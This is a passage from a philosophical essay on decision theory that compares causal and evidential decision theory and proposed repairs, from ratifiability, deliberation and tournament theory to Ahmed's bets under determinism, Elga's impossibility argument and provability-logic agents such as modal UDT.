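If you start out sure that you won't press, CDT recommends pressing. Once you decide to press, you are nearly certain that pressing will kill you, and CDT then recommends not pressing. EDT recommends not pressing from the start, because it values pressing at −85.

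The argument that CDT does as well as any algorithm on action-determined problems assumes that the agent knows how likely each act is to produce each outcome. No predictor is reacting to the agent's decision here, but those chances depend on something she doesn't know about herself, and her choice is evidence about it. The same was true in Newcomb's Soda, but it made no difference there because vanilla was worth $1,000 more whichever soda the agent had drunk.

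Some philosophers deny that the button adds anything to the case against CDT. Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argues that Egan's cases don't refute CDT if Newcomb's problem doesn't. *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths* also appeals to Newcomb's problem, where causal decision theorists already accept that an act can be bad news without being a bad act. Pressing the button is bad news about something you can't change. The two cases still differ, because a two-boxer who learns she is taking both boxes still thinks this is better than taking one, whereas someone who learns she is pressing the button wishes she weren't.

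### Which problems cause the trouble

We can describe this difference with Richard Jeffrey's term *ratifiable*. An option is ratifiable if it still looks best once you suppose that you have chosen it. Let V_X(Y) be the causal expected utility of Y, calculated with the probabilities you would have if you learned that you were choosing X. Then X is ratifiable if V_X(X) is at least as high as V_X(Y) for every other option Y.

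Only two-boxing is ratifiable in Newcomb's problem, and neither option is ratifiable in the button case. Other problems have more than one ratifiable option. In Pruss's example, a nearly perfect predictor puts $100 in whichever of two boxes she thinks you will choose, so each box looks best if you suppose you will choose it. If choosing Box A also costs $10, and you think there is a 75% chance that you will choose it, CDT values A at about $65 and B at about $25, so you choose A and pay the fee. Pruss thinks this is a mistake, since you could almost certainly get the $100 without a fee by choosing B.

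CDT has no such trouble with two options if exactly one of them is ratifiable. Suppose that X is ratifiable and Y isn't, and let p be your probability of choosing X. CDT's preference for X over Y is

p × [V_X(X) − V_X(Y)] + (1 − p) × [V_Y(X) − V_Y(Y)]

The first bracket is at least zero because X is ratifiable, and the second is positive because Y isn't. So CDT never favors Y, whatever you expect to do.

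With three options, a single ratifiable option isn't enough. Pruss describes three boxes:

| | Predictor forecast A | Predictor forecast B | Predictor forecast C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | $100 | $150 | $0 |
| Take B | $140 | $90 | $0 |
| Take C | $0 | $0 | $1 |

If you choose A or B, you will wish you had chosen the other. Only C is ratifiable, but CDT recommends it only if you were already almost sure to take it.

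So we should narrow the class of problems that CDT handles to those in which the same option has the highest causal expected utility whatever you expect to do. The umbrella, the exam and Newcomb's problem all belong to this class. The natural superclass drops this condition, which adds problems with no ratifiable option, problems with several ratifiable options, and problems like Pruss's three boxes.

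### Choosing only what you can ratify

Jeffrey's repair was to choose only ratifiable options. According to Skyrms's *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (1990), Newcomb's problem had convinced Jeffrey that the best act isn't always the one with the highest value under EDT, and he wanted to handle such cases within his own system. Others added the same requirement to CDT. Schwarz illustrates why with a choice between a black box and a white box. You think the white box is equally likely to hold $1,000,000 or $1, so CDT values it at $500,000.50. But choosing it would reveal that it almost certainly holds $1 and that the black box holds $1,000, and it seems wrong to ignore this evidence.

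An agent applies the rule by supposing each option chosen in turn, recalculating the causal expected utilities, and discarding the option if another then has a higher one. In the old class, this leaves CDT's answer. With the button, it discards both options, and in Damascus it discards both cities, with or without the friends in Aleppo.

In *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, Wedgwood accepts that there may be no rational choice in the original Damascus case. He doesn't accept this for the button case, where you obviously shouldn't press it. We could add a rule that every option is permissible when none is ratifiable, but then pressing the button would be permissible too.

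Pruss's three boxes are a different kind of counterexample, because the rule selects C, which pays only $1. To persuade anyone unsure that this is wrong, Pruss changes A to hold $51 if the predictor forecast A or B, and B to hold $50 in those cases. A is now ratifiable and clearly better than C. But the changes only lowered the payoffs of A and B, so if C isn't the right choice after them, it can't have been the right choice before.

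A commenter on Pruss's post had suggested taking the *best* ratifiable option, or more generally jumping to the best equilibrium. This helps if being undecided between A and B can count as an equilibrium, but not if the three boxes are the only candidates, because C is the only ratifiable box.

### Deliberating until nothing changes

Skyrms, Frank Arntzenius and Joyce developed models in which deliberation can end in such a state. The agent starts with some probability for each of her options and calculates their causal expected utilities. She then shifts probability towards the options that look better, which changes her beliefs about the world, and calculates again. She stops when she has no further reason to shift.

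In the button case, she shifts towards pressing when p is below 1/18 and away from it when p is above. She therefore settles at 1/18, where she has a 10% probability of being a psychopath and both options are worth 0. In Damascus, she settles at 50% for each city, or at 55% for Aleppo if her friends are there. In the old class, she becomes certain of the option CDT recommends.

With Pruss's three boxes, she can settle at 60% for A and 40% for B. At those probabilities, each is worth $120:

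- A: 0.6 × $100 + 0.4 × $150 = $120
- B: 0.6 × $140 + 0.4 × $90 = $120

C is worth nothing to her unless she thinks she might take it. Being certain that she will take C is also an equilibrium, so the model still needs a way to choose between equilibria. Schwarz considers allowing all of them, or only those that deliberation could reach, but prefers to allow only the best.

Schwarz also uses this model to defend CDT against Egan. In his view, CDT requires a rational agent to become undecided about pressing the button, rather than to press it, and to become unsure whether she is a psychopath.

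However, she still has to either press the button or not. Having a 1/18 probability of pressing is different from planning to press if a fair 18-sided die lands on 1, and she may have no way to carry out such a plan. According to Podgorski, Joyce answers by treating a decision as a kind of self-fulfilling belief about what you will do, which makes being undecided a kind of decision. But someone who asked whether to press the button will probably feel that this doesn't answer the question. The theory also gives her no reason against pressing, since both options are worth 0.

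Ahmed's *Dicing with Death* is harder to answer. Suppose you face the Damascus problem without the friends, but can pay a fee of 1 to let a coin choose your city. Death can't predict the coin, so paying gives you an even chance of surviving, worth 499 after the fee. If you choose a city yourself, Death will almost certainly be there.

CDT never recommends buying the coin. The values of the two cities, 1,000 × (1 − q) and 1,000 × q, add up to 1,000, so at least one city is always worth 500 or more, while the coin is worth 500 minus its fee. The deliberating agent settles at 50% for each city, where both are worth 500, and doesn't buy the coin. She thinks she has an even chance of surviving, but Death has already predicted which city she will end up in.

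The game in which CDT agents turn down a sure $40 has a similar structure. Spencer and Wells, who call it *The Frustrater*, think that even an ideally rational agent has to take the $40. Solomon, in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, replies that people want the $40 because they dislike risk, and that causal decision theorists can treat this preference like other cases of risk aversion. Solomon thinks this may also somewhat weaken the objection from the button case. But risk aversion doesn't explain why anyone would buy Ahmed's coin. To an agent who thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, the coin is exactly as risky as a free choice and costs more.

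Schwarz admits that some problems have no equilibrium, because no act is ratifiable and no state of indecision is stable, and he isn't sure what to say about them. For example, suppose Death goes to whichever city you lean towards, however slightly, and to Aleppo if you are balanced. If you lean towards either city, the other looks better, and if you are balanced, Damascus looks better.

CDT can also be unstable in cases where it seemed stable. Neal argued in 2026 that CDT takes one box in Newcomb's problem if you might be the predictor's simulation. He finds that the same assumption can make CDT unstable in Newcomb Insurance, where you also bet on the forecast. He thinks reasonable ways of resolving the instability lead to a sensible decision in that problem.

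### Measuring against a benchmark

Wedgwood drops the requirement that a choice must still look best once you have made it. He starts from Gandalf's remark to Frodo, in Tolkien's story, that people can't decide which times they live in, only what to do with them. Similarly, you can't choose which state of the world you are in, so Wedgwood thinks all that matters is how your options compare within each state.

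In each state, he measures every option against a *benchmark*, which is the midpoint between the options' values when there are two. He then averages these comparative values across states, using EDT's probabilities, which are conditional on choosing the option. He defends the conditional probabilities with an analogy to belief. Your evidence might make it nearly certain that it is raining and that you don't believe it is raining. You still shouldn't believe both, because the second claim would be false if you did.

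For the button, the benchmarks are −45 if you are a psychopath and 5 if you aren't:

| | Psychopath | Not a psychopath | Expected comparative value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press | −45 | 5 | 0.95 × (−45) + 0.05 × 5 = −42.5 |
| Don't press | 45 | −5 | 0.05 × 45 + 0.95 × (−5) = −2.5 |

So you shouldn't press. In the Damascus case with friends in Aleppo, if Death's predictions are treated as certain to be right, staying scores −450 because going would have been 900 better. Going scores −550, so you stay. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing scores $500 and one-boxing scores −$500 in both states, so you take both boxes.

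Benchmark theory and EDT agree about the button and about Damascus, but Wedgwood gives a case where they disagree. If the predictor forecast Left, the left box holds $100 and the right one $120. If she forecast Right, the left box holds $1,000 and the right one $500. EDT recommends Right, since $500 is more than $100. Benchmark theory recommends Left, because you would give up only $20 by taking Left but $500 by taking Right. Wedgwood thinks EDT's choice is an attempt to get good news about the boxes, but reports that many philosophers he asked disagreed.

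The rule runs into trouble when there are more than two options. The obvious benchmark is then the average of all of them, which lets bad options affect the choice between good ones. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem you can also walk away with nothing, and that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if she foresees this. Treat her as perfectly accurate:

- If you take one box, the options are worth $1,000,000, $1,001,000 and $0, with an average of $667,000. One-boxing is $333,000 above it.
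- If you take both boxes, the options are worth $0, $1,000 and $0, with an average of about $333. Two-boxing is about $667 above it.

The rule now recommends one-boxing, just because you could have walked away.

Wedgwood's solution to this problem is to first exclude options that don't deserve to be taken seriously, including any option that another one dominates and any that you are virtually certain never to choose. Podgorski replies that EDT would also recommend taking both boxes if we excluded dominated options first.

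He also describes a case, adapted from one of Egan's, in which the exclusion makes a tiny payoff matter enormously. You can now flee to Babylon as well, where Death's relatives will kill you unpleasantly. If Death predicts Babylon, they will find you wherever you are. With slightly rounded numbers, the payoffs are:

| | Death predicts Aleppo | Death predicts Damascus | Death predicts Babylon |
|---|---|---|---|
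| Stay in Aleppo | 100 | 1,100 | −1 |
| Go to Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | −1 |
| Go to Babylon | −1 | −1 | −0.99 |

Aleppo is 266 below its average and Damascus is 366 below, but Babylon is slightly above, so averaging selects Babylon. If the −0.99 were −1.01, Aleppo would dominate Babylon, and Wedgwood would exclude Babylon. A difference of 0.02 therefore decides whether Babylon is an option you shouldn't consider or the one you have to choose. Wedgwood could still exclude Babylon at −0.99 by arguing that you would never go there, but then he would need to know what you would choose before applying the theory. Babylon is also the only ratifiable option, so Jeffrey's rule selects it too.

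### Comparing options in pairs

Pruss arrived at a simpler rule for two options, X and Y. You work out how much better X would look than Y if you had chosen X, do the same for Y, and choose the option with the higher margin. He then found that the philosopher David James Barnett had already proposed this rule under the name *graded ratifiability*. Unlike Jeffrey's test, which checks only whether a margin is negative, Barnett's rule also measures how negative it is.

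| | Margin if you choose the first option | Margin if you choose the second | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press / don't press | −85 | −5 | Don't press |
| Aleppo / Damascus, with friends in Aleppo | −900 | −1,100 | Stay in Aleppo |
| One box / both boxes | −$1,000 | $1,000 | Both boxes |

With two options, these margins are always twice Wedgwood's scores, so the two theories recommend the same choices. In *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, Gallow (2020) defends the related idea that a causal decision theorist should attend to the news that an act would make things worse but ignore other kinds of news.

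Pruss called his rule gerrymandered and didn't know how to extend it to three options. Podgorski's *tournament decision theory* extends it by comparing every pair of options, like teams in a round-robin tournament. The permissible options are the winners, which can be defined in several ways. Podgorski uses the smallest set of options that beats everything outside the set.

In the Babylon case, Aleppo beats both other options, so you stay in Aleppo. Box A likewise beats both other boxes in Pruss's three-box case. In *Dicing with Death*, buying the coin has a margin of −1 against either city, while each city has a margin of −499 against buying the coin, so you buy it. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes beats both taking one and walking away, so the option of walking away can't change the result.

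But a tournament can go round in a circle. Wedgwood uses such a case to show that his own theory makes choices depend on which other options are available:

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Box A | $0 | $900 |
| Box B | $2,000 | $0 |
| Box C | $0 | $1,800 |

If you choose A or B, state 2 has a 90% chance, and if you choose C, state 1 does. A box's margin over another is how much more you would expect it to hold if you chose it. A beats B by a margin of $610 to −$610, B beats C by −$1,420 to −$1,620, and C beats A by $90 to −$810. The smallest set that beats everything outside it therefore contains all three boxes, so you may take any of them, including A, even though C never holds less than A and sometimes holds twice as much.

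Podgorski argues that tournament theory can't go as badly wrong as the benchmark rule. If one option dominates another, it wins their match, so it belongs to the set of winners whenever the dominated option does. The theory may therefore permit a dominated option, but never requires one. Two-boxers may still object, because the usual case for two-boxing is that you should *never* take a dominated option.

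### Several extensions of one class

The repairs also differ on problems with more than one ratifiable option. Podgorski discusses a predictor who offers you Box A or Box B. If she predicted you would take A, she put $10,000 in A and left B empty. If she predicted B, she paid $1,000,000 into your bank account yesterday, left A empty and put $1,000 in B. You keep the $1,000,000 whichever box you take.

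Both boxes are ratifiable. EDT recommends B, because choosing it is a sign that you are a millionaire. The margins are $10,000 for A and $1,000 for B, so benchmark theory and tournament theory recommend A. Deliberation leads to A if your initial probability of choosing A is above 1/11, and to B otherwise. If you instead jump straight to the better equilibrium, you choose B.

| | Button | Damascus, with friends in Aleppo | Bank payment |
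|---|---|---|---|
| Ratifiability | neither option | neither option | either box |
| Deliberation | 1/18 for pressing | 55% for staying | A or B, depending on the start |
| Benchmark theory | don't press | stay | A |
| Tournament theory | don't press | stay | A |
| EDT | don't press | stay | B |

Every theory in the table except EDT gives the same answer as CDT on two-option problems in the old class. With more options, the walk-away version of Newcomb's problem counts against benchmark theory unless the theory first excludes some options. Problems in the old class can therefore rule out a repair, but they can't distinguish between ratifiability, deliberation and tournaments, because all three recommend CDT's option whenever that option is best regardless of what you expect to do.

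In *Decision-theoretic paradoxes as voting paradoxes*, Briggs (2010) proved that no rule for ranking options can always meet both of two conditions we might want it to meet. The paper, whose result Podgorski restates, treats each option as both a candidate and a voter. Option X votes by ranking all the options according to V_X. The first condition is that the rule ranks one option above another if some votes favor it and none favor the other. The second is that the rule's ranking of two options depends only on those two options' votes.

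EDT ranks each option by its expected value on the supposition that you choose it. It therefore meets the second condition, but it violates the first in Newcomb's problem, where two-boxing looks better whichever option you suppose you will choose. Wedgwood also drops the first condition, because he sees no reason why an option should have to look good on the supposition that you choose a different one. Podgorski doesn't rank the options on a single scale. The drawback is that his theory produces ties, like the one that lets you take Box A.

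These are disagreements about what a choice should be sensitive to. A causal decision theorist can't settle them by consulting the verdicts she already accepts, because in the old class of problems, the option that wins by the largest margin is also the one she would never regret and the one her deliberation would settle on.

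## Bets on the past and the laws: combining evidential and causal theory

Ratifiability, deliberation and tournaments all keep CDT's advice when one option looks best whatever you expect to do. The philosopher Arif Ahmed devised bets where CDT recommends such an option, yet following its advice seems certain to lose money. The bets assume *determinism*, the thesis that the laws of nature and the complete state of the world at any one time together settle what happens at every other time.

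### A bet you are sure to lose

In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Ahmed describes Suzie, who believes in determinism but also believes she chooses freely. She must take one of two bets that Billie offers her, raising her hand for Bet 1 or lowering it for Bet 2. Both bets are on P, the proposition that the state of the world on a certain day in 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that she will now lower her hand.

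| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 (raise hand) | $10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 (lower hand) | $1 | −$10 |

Suzie can't affect the laws or what the world was like in 10 million BC. CDT therefore uses the same probability of P, call it p, for both bets:

- Bet 1: 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1
- Bet 2: p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

Bet 1 is worth $9 more than Bet 2 whatever p is, so a CDT agent raises her hand. But Suzie knows that she loses $1 if she raises her hand, because P is then false, and wins $1 if she lowers it, because P is then true. EDT uses the probability of P given each act, which is 0 for raising and 1 for lowering, so an EDT agent takes Bet 2. Billie could repeat the game and take as many dollars as he liked from a CDT agent.

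Ahmed compares CDT's mistake to one you could make when betting on tennis. An oracle tells you that Federer will win 95% of his future matches against Nadal, but that Nadal will win all of those on clay. If the next match is on clay, you should ignore the 95%. Ahmed thinks CDT in effect uses the 95% when it considers how Bet 1 would do in worlds that Suzie knows are not actual.

The problem arises even without strict determinism. Suppose the laws make a proposition Q about the past 20% likely if she takes a first bet and 80% likely if she takes a second. The first pays $3 if Q is true and loses $1 otherwise, and the second pays $1 if Q is true and loses $3 otherwise. CDT recommends the first bet because it does better whether or not Q is true, but that bet loses 20 cents on average, while the second gains 20 cents.

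If we add $10 to every payoff in Suzie's table, Bet 2 is worth $11 or nothing, and Bet 1 is worth $20 or $9. This is Newcomb's problem with $11 in the opaque box, $9 in the transparent one, and the ancient past as a perfect predictor. Ahmed agrees that the cases are alike but thinks his is harder to dismiss. Everyone he has asked, in seminars and in pubs, prefers Bet 2, including people who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. His case also involves belief in determinism, which isn't eccentric the way belief in an unerring predictor is.

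Schwarz, in *Fixing the Past and the Laws*, suspects that people prefer Bet 2 because of how Ahmed tells the story. Billie presumably settles the bets by watching Suzie's hand. The payoffs then depend on her hand, not on the distant past, and CDT agrees that she should lower it. To test CDT, we have to suppose that Suzie simply cares what the world was like in 10 million BC. Schwarz has no strong intuition about that version, but leans towards the causal answer.

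### Betting against what you believe

Schwarz finds a second case of Ahmed's more troubling. In it, you are confident that a particular deterministic theory, L, states the true laws of nature. Someone asks you whether it does, and you care only about giving a true answer. You should obviously say yes.

CDT's answer depends on what would have happened if you had acted differently. On Lewis's influential account, the past would have been the same until just before your act, when a small "miracle" (a violation of the actual laws) would have led you to act differently. Suppose that L is true and you say yes. If you had said no, a miracle would have made L false, so "no" would also have been true. Now suppose that L is true and you say no. You are wrong, but you would also have been wrong to say yes, because a miracle would then have made L false.

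So whenever "yes" would be a true answer, "no" would be too. CDT therefore permits you to deny a theory you are confident of, and requires you to deny it if there is any chance that L is false whatever you do.

EDT looks right in these cases, and CDT looks right in the chewing gum case. If both judgements are correct, a repair needs one rule for a class of problems that includes all of these cases and the chewing gum case.

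### Kment's single rule

Schwarz's earlier post *Decision-making under determinism* identifies the source of the problem. You control neither the past nor the laws, so CDT seems to require holding both fixed while you compare your options. But if determinism is true, the past and the laws together entail what you will do, so you can't hold both fixed and imagine doing something else.

Boris Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* starts from the facts that your decision doesn't causally affect, which he calls *unaffected facts*. They include the laws and, if there is no backwards causation, the whole past. Kment thinks it is wishful thinking to consider worlds where these facts are different. He thinks you should evaluate an act by the possible worlds where you do it and every unaffected fact is as it actually is.

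If the unaffected facts already rule an act out, no such world exists. Kment's solution is to evaluate each act on the assumption that it is *compatible* with the unaffected facts. Let each b be a complete description of what those facts might be, and let ◇A be the claim that they are compatible with act A. The value of A is then

K(A) = Σ P(b | ◇A) × u(A, b)

where u(A, b) is the utility of the outcome that A and b together entail. For Suzie, assuming that the facts are compatible with raising her hand means assuming that P is false, so Bet 1 is worth −$1. By the same reasoning, Bet 2 is worth $1, and she takes it.

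The rule turns into one of the old theories at each extreme:

- If you are certain that the unaffected facts settle your act, then they are compatible with A only if you do A. P(b | ◇A) is therefore the same as P(b | A), and the rule is EDT.
- If you are certain that they leave all your options open, ◇A tells you nothing new. P(b | ◇A) is therefore the same as P(b), and the rule is CDT.

In between, let w be the probability, given ◇A, that the unaffected facts settle your act. Then

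K(A) = w × V(A) + (1 − w) × U(A)

where you calculate EDT's value V on the assumption that they do settle it, and CDT's value U on the assumption that they don't. This resembles Nozick's weighted mix of the two theories, but Nozick didn't say where the weight comes from, and here it comes from your beliefs.

### Newcomb's problem and dominance

In Kment's version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor is right 99% of the time. Suppose you think the opaque box has an even chance of being full. If you are certain that the unaffected facts leave your choice open, the expected value is $500,000 for taking one box and $501,000 for taking both, so you take both. If you are certain that they settle your choice, the expected value is $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, so you take one.

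Kment therefore has to give up the principle that you should choose the better row whenever your act doesn't affect the columns. He thinks Suzie's bets are a reason to give it up anyway, since she would take a certain loss by following it. In his restricted version, you may reason by dominance only if the columns keep the same probabilities when you assume, for each act in turn, that the act is compatible with the unaffected facts.

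The switch between the two answers can be abrupt. Suppose you believe that the unaffected facts give one of your choices a 99% chance, then 99.9%, then 99.99%, and so on. At each step, two-boxing is better by $1,000. But once you believe that the facts settle your choice completely, one-boxing is better by $979,000. Kment replies that the probability of the million, given that one-boxing is compatible with the facts, also jumps at that point. This explains the switch, but anyone who finds it implausible has a reason to doubt that you should assume one-boxing is compatible with the facts.

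The chewing-gum case is a bigger problem for a rule meant to cover both classes. An agent who is certain of determinism follows EDT there too, so she refuses the gum unless she can notice a craving that screens off the evidence. Suzie would win a dollar from Billie and then refuse gum that protects her from a fatal abscess.

She doesn't even have to be certain. Let d be her probability that the unaffected facts settle her act. Suppose that she thinks she is equally likely to chew or abstain, and that the statistics hold whether or not determinism is true. Assuming that one act is compatible with the facts rules out half of the deterministic possibilities, so

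w = (d/2) / (d/2 + 1 − d) = d / (2 − d)

With the death rates used earlier and an even chance that she has the gene, she refuses the gum once d is above about 18%. In Newcomb's problem with a 90% accurate predictor, she takes one box once d is above about 0.25%. She starts eating chocolate ice cream in Newcomb's Soda at the same threshold, because the numbers are the same. The rule therefore agrees with CDT on the medical cases only for people who are fairly sure that nothing outside their control determines what they do.

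Another candidate comes from the philosopher Cian Dorr, who argued in 2016 that if you had acted differently, the laws would still have held, but microscopic details of the past would have been different all along. CDT then recommends the correct bet in both of Ahmed's cases. Large-scale facts, such as who has the gene and what is in the opaque box, would presumably have been the same, so CDT still recommends chewing the gum and taking both boxes.

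Schwarz objects that lowering your hand doesn't *bring about* the past you want, so it is unclear why that past should count in favor of lowering it. Kment rewords the bet so that P is about what the *actual* past, combined with whatever laws hold, would make you do. Dorr's version of CDT then recommends the sure loss again. But bets about what is actual can be misleading. Schwarz points out that CDT even seems to recommend betting against "everything is just as it actually is", because if you had bet against it, something would have been different.

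### Elga's impossibility argument

*Confession of a causal decision theorist* (Elga 2021) asks whether any theory could recommend both answering yes to the question about the laws and taking both boxes. Elga considers theories on which an act's value is its expected utility *on the supposition* that you do it. These include EDT, the standard versions of CDT and Kment's theory, which differ in how supposing an act changes your probabilities. Elga's argument requires only that the changed values are still probabilities and that the supposed act has probability 1.

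Let D be a deterministic theory of the laws that you think is more likely true than false. Let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900 is one that, under D, leads to your raising your hand now. You have the same beliefs in two separate decisions:

- *Betting on the laws.* Raising your hand endorses D, and not raising it denies D. A true answer is worth 1 and a false one is worth 0.
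- *Newcomb on the past.* You get a large prize M if H is true, whatever you do, and a small prize T if you don't raise your hand.

Someone who takes two boxes because she can't affect their contents should keep her hand down in the second decision, because she can't affect what the world was like in 1900. The next table shows the probabilities that a theory might assign on the supposition of each act:

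| | H and D | H, not D | D, not H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppose you raise your hand | a | b | 0 | c |
| Suppose you don't | 0 | d | e | f |

The zeros are there because if D is true, you raise your hand exactly when H is true. Endorsing D is worth a, the probability that D is true if you raise your hand. Denying it is worth d + f, the probability that D is false if you don't. To endorse D, the theory needs

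a > d + f

In the second decision, raising your hand is worth M × (a + b), and not raising it is worth M × d + T. A theory that keeps the hand down however large M is compared with T needs

a + b ≤ d

The first condition implies that a > d, since f can't be negative. The second implies that a ≤ d, since b can't be negative, so no theory can satisfy both.

Elga also shows why a causal decision theorist can't get what she wants by holding fixed everything outside her control. If supposing an act doesn't change the probability of H, then a + b = d. If it doesn't change the probability of D, then a = e. The second row adds up to 1, so 2a + b + f = 1, and a can't be more than one half. But a is her probability for D, which we assumed was more than one half.

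So if a superclass contains all decisions of these two kinds, no theory that uses a single rule of supposition, including any not yet proposed, can both endorse the laws and take two boxes throughout it. This result depends on including all such decisions, because with prizes fixed at $1,000,000 and $1,000 the second condition is only a + b < d + 0.001. That leaves a tiny range where a theory could give both answers, but a large enough M would eliminate it.

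The argument doesn't rule out following EDT on Ahmed's bets and CDT on the chewing gum, since a theory can recommend chewing without recommending that you keep your hand down in *Newcomb on the past*. Kment's theory gives up two-boxing in that case. Suppose you are 90% sure of D, expect to raise your hand half the time, and think that if D is false, your choice is open and H has a 50% chance. Kment's rule then gives H a probability of 91% if you raise your hand and 9% if you don't, so it recommends raising your hand.

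Kment also gives up endorsing the laws in some cases. Suppose there is a 60% chance that L, a theory of the laws, is true and determines that you will deny it, a 10% chance that L is true and determines that you will affirm it, and a 30% chance that L is false and you could do either. When you evaluate affirming L, you discard the 60% case because it rules out affirming, which leaves a 25% chance of being right. When you evaluate denying L, you discard the 10% case for the same reason, which leaves a 33% chance. So on Kment's view you should deny L, even though you are 70% sure it is true. Kment finds this plausible on reflection, but it is close to the advice from CDT that seemed absurd.

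Elga's argument also doesn't cover theories that evaluate an act without supposing that it is performed. Benchmark theory, which compares your options within each state, recommends endorsing the laws and taking both boxes. If we use the columns of Suzie's table as the states, it also recommends her losing bet, because that bet is $9 better in each column.

### Fusco: beliefs that change as you deliberate

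In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco (2023) defends CDT by treating the laws as a predictor, D. H is then the proposition that D predicts you will raise your hand. As you become more confident that you will raise it, you become more confident that D predicted this. You may begin Elga's two decisions with the same beliefs, but because the prizes differ, deliberation can change those beliefs differently before you act.

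In her example, a good predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she forecast that you would stay there, or $15 in Secaucus if she forecast that you would go there. You start out 75% confident that you will stay. Staying then has an expected value of $7.50 and going $3.75, so you become more confident that you will stay, until you are certain. In a second problem, the predictor has put $20 in your bank account if she forecast that you would stay, and there is $5 in Secaucus either way. Going is always worth $5 more, so you become certain that you will go.

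No single set of final probabilities supports both choices, but an agent can start from one set and make both. Fusco thinks Elga's argument establishes only the first of these claims, while a case against CDT requires denying the second. If you faced both problems at once, you would have to add up the payoffs:

| | Forecast: Hoboken | Forecast: Secaucus |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Hoboken | $30 | $0 |
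| Go to Secaucus | $25 | $20 |

Neither row dominates now, so a two-boxer has no commitment to going.

This responds to the assumption that the agent's probabilities are the same in both decisions, but it doesn't show that CDT can endorse the laws. If a CDT agent holds the past fixed, then a + b = d, so a is at most d and denying D is at least as good as endorsing it. This is true whatever her probabilities are, even after she has deliberated. To endorse D, she has to hold the laws fixed in the first decision, and to take two boxes, she has to hold the past fixed in the second. The two verdicts therefore depend on whether the past or the laws would have been different if the agent had acted otherwise, and Fusco takes no position on that.

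### Holding different things fixed

*Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, by McNamara, makes this switch part of the theory. What we hold fixed when we imagine something different often depends on context. For example, if we are thinking about modern armies, we would say that Caesar would have used nuclear weapons had he fought in Korea. If we are thinking about Caesar's own army, we would say he would have used catapults. McNamara proposes that the payoffs in a decision make certain questions salient, and that you should hold the answers fixed as long as your act doesn't affect them. When you bet on the laws, the question is whether L is true, so you hold that fixed and endorse L. In Newcomb's problem, the question is what is in the opaque box, so you hold that fixed and take both boxes.

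Elga had mentioned context-dependent supposition as a way to avoid his argument, which assumes the same rule of supposition in both decisions. But it is hard to say which context you are in. Suzie's decision raises two questions, whether P is true and whether the laws hold. If she holds the answer to the first fixed, she takes the losing bet, and if she holds the answer to the second fixed, she takes the winning one. McNamara thinks she should take the winning bet, and adds a way to handle such conflicts. But Suzie's payoff table differs from a Newcomb table only by $10 in every cell, so the payoffs alone can't explain why she should follow dominance in one case and not in the other.

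Other causal decision theorists change what you may suppose, or deny that you have a decision to make. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (Williamson and Sandgren) suggests using impossible worlds, where the past and the laws are the same but you act differently. This replaces the zeros in Elga's table with positive numbers, and requires the same sort of impossible supposition that makes FDT hard to state. Joyce holds that if L is true, you have only one possible act and so no real choice, and that you should therefore decide as though L were false.

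Kment replies with a bet on determinism itself. Betting that it is true wins $1,000,000 if it is and nothing otherwise. Betting that it is false loses $1,000,000 if it is true and wins $1 otherwise. If only the case where determinism is false should count in your decision, you should risk $1,000,000 to win $1, even if you are almost certain that determinism is true.

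## What can be proved about a class of problems

Elga's proof covers every theory that uses a single rule of supposition, but only two kinds of decision. To prove that a theory solves a whole class of problems, or that no theory can, we need exact definitions of a problem, a theory and the best possible result. Researchers at and around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute defined all three by treating agents and their surroundings as programs and having the agents choose by proving theorems.

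### Programs that reason about each other

*Provability logic* adds one symbol, □, to ordinary logic. The formula □φ means that φ is provable from Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* describes the logic as a way to investigate what such axioms can express about their own provability. The symbol ⊥ stands for a contradiction, so ¬□⊥ means that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Gödel showed in 1931 that if Peano arithmetic is consistent, it can't prove ¬□⊥.

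*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses this logic to study programs that read each other's source code before they play. Suppose each of two programs cooperates if it can prove that the other will. Let C be the claim that both cooperate, and □C the claim that C is provable. Then C is true exactly when □C is, and arithmetic can prove this. Löb's theorem states that if arithmetic proves □C → C, it also proves C. So both programs find the proofs they need and cooperate, even if their code isn't identical.

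Benja Fallenstein applied the same tools to decision problems, building on a version of updateless decision theory (UDT) by Vladimir Slepnev. In this setting, Newcomb's problem is a *universe* program that runs the agent program twice:

- It runs the agent to fill the opaque box, and puts in $1,000,000 if the agent returns "one box".
- It runs the agent again to see what it takes, and pays out the contents.

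The agent has the universe's source code but can't run it, because the universe would run the agent, which would run the universe, and so on forever. Instead, the agent looks for proofs about what the universe returns. In the logic, an agent's formulas can therefore mention the universe only inside a box. A theorem about self-referring formulas then guarantees that every pairing of a theory with a problem has exactly one result.

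*Modal UDT* is a theory of this kind. It starts with the best outcome and checks each act in turn for a proof that "if I take this act, I get this outcome". It takes the first act for which it finds one. If no act has such a proof, it moves on to the next-best outcome, and if it runs out of outcomes, it takes a default act. No ordinary program can tell in general whether a proof exists, but there is an efficient test for sentences of provability logic. Fallenstein and Nate Soares used this test in 2015 to write a program that works out what modal UDT does on a given problem.

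In Newcomb's problem, the agent first searches for a proof that an action pays $1,001,000. The universe's code implies that one-boxing pays exactly $1,000,000, so a proof that it pays $1,001,000 would also prove that the agent doesn't one-box. But the agent would one-box if it found this proof, so arithmetic would have proved something false. The same reasoning rules out a proof that two-boxing pays $1,001,000. Assuming that arithmetic proves only truths, the agent therefore moves on to $1,000,000, finds a proof for one-boxing, and stops searching.

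### Extensional problems

An *extensional* problem is one in which any two agents that take the same action get the same outcome. If a and b are the acts of two agents and P(a) and P(b) are their outcomes, the condition is

(a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b))

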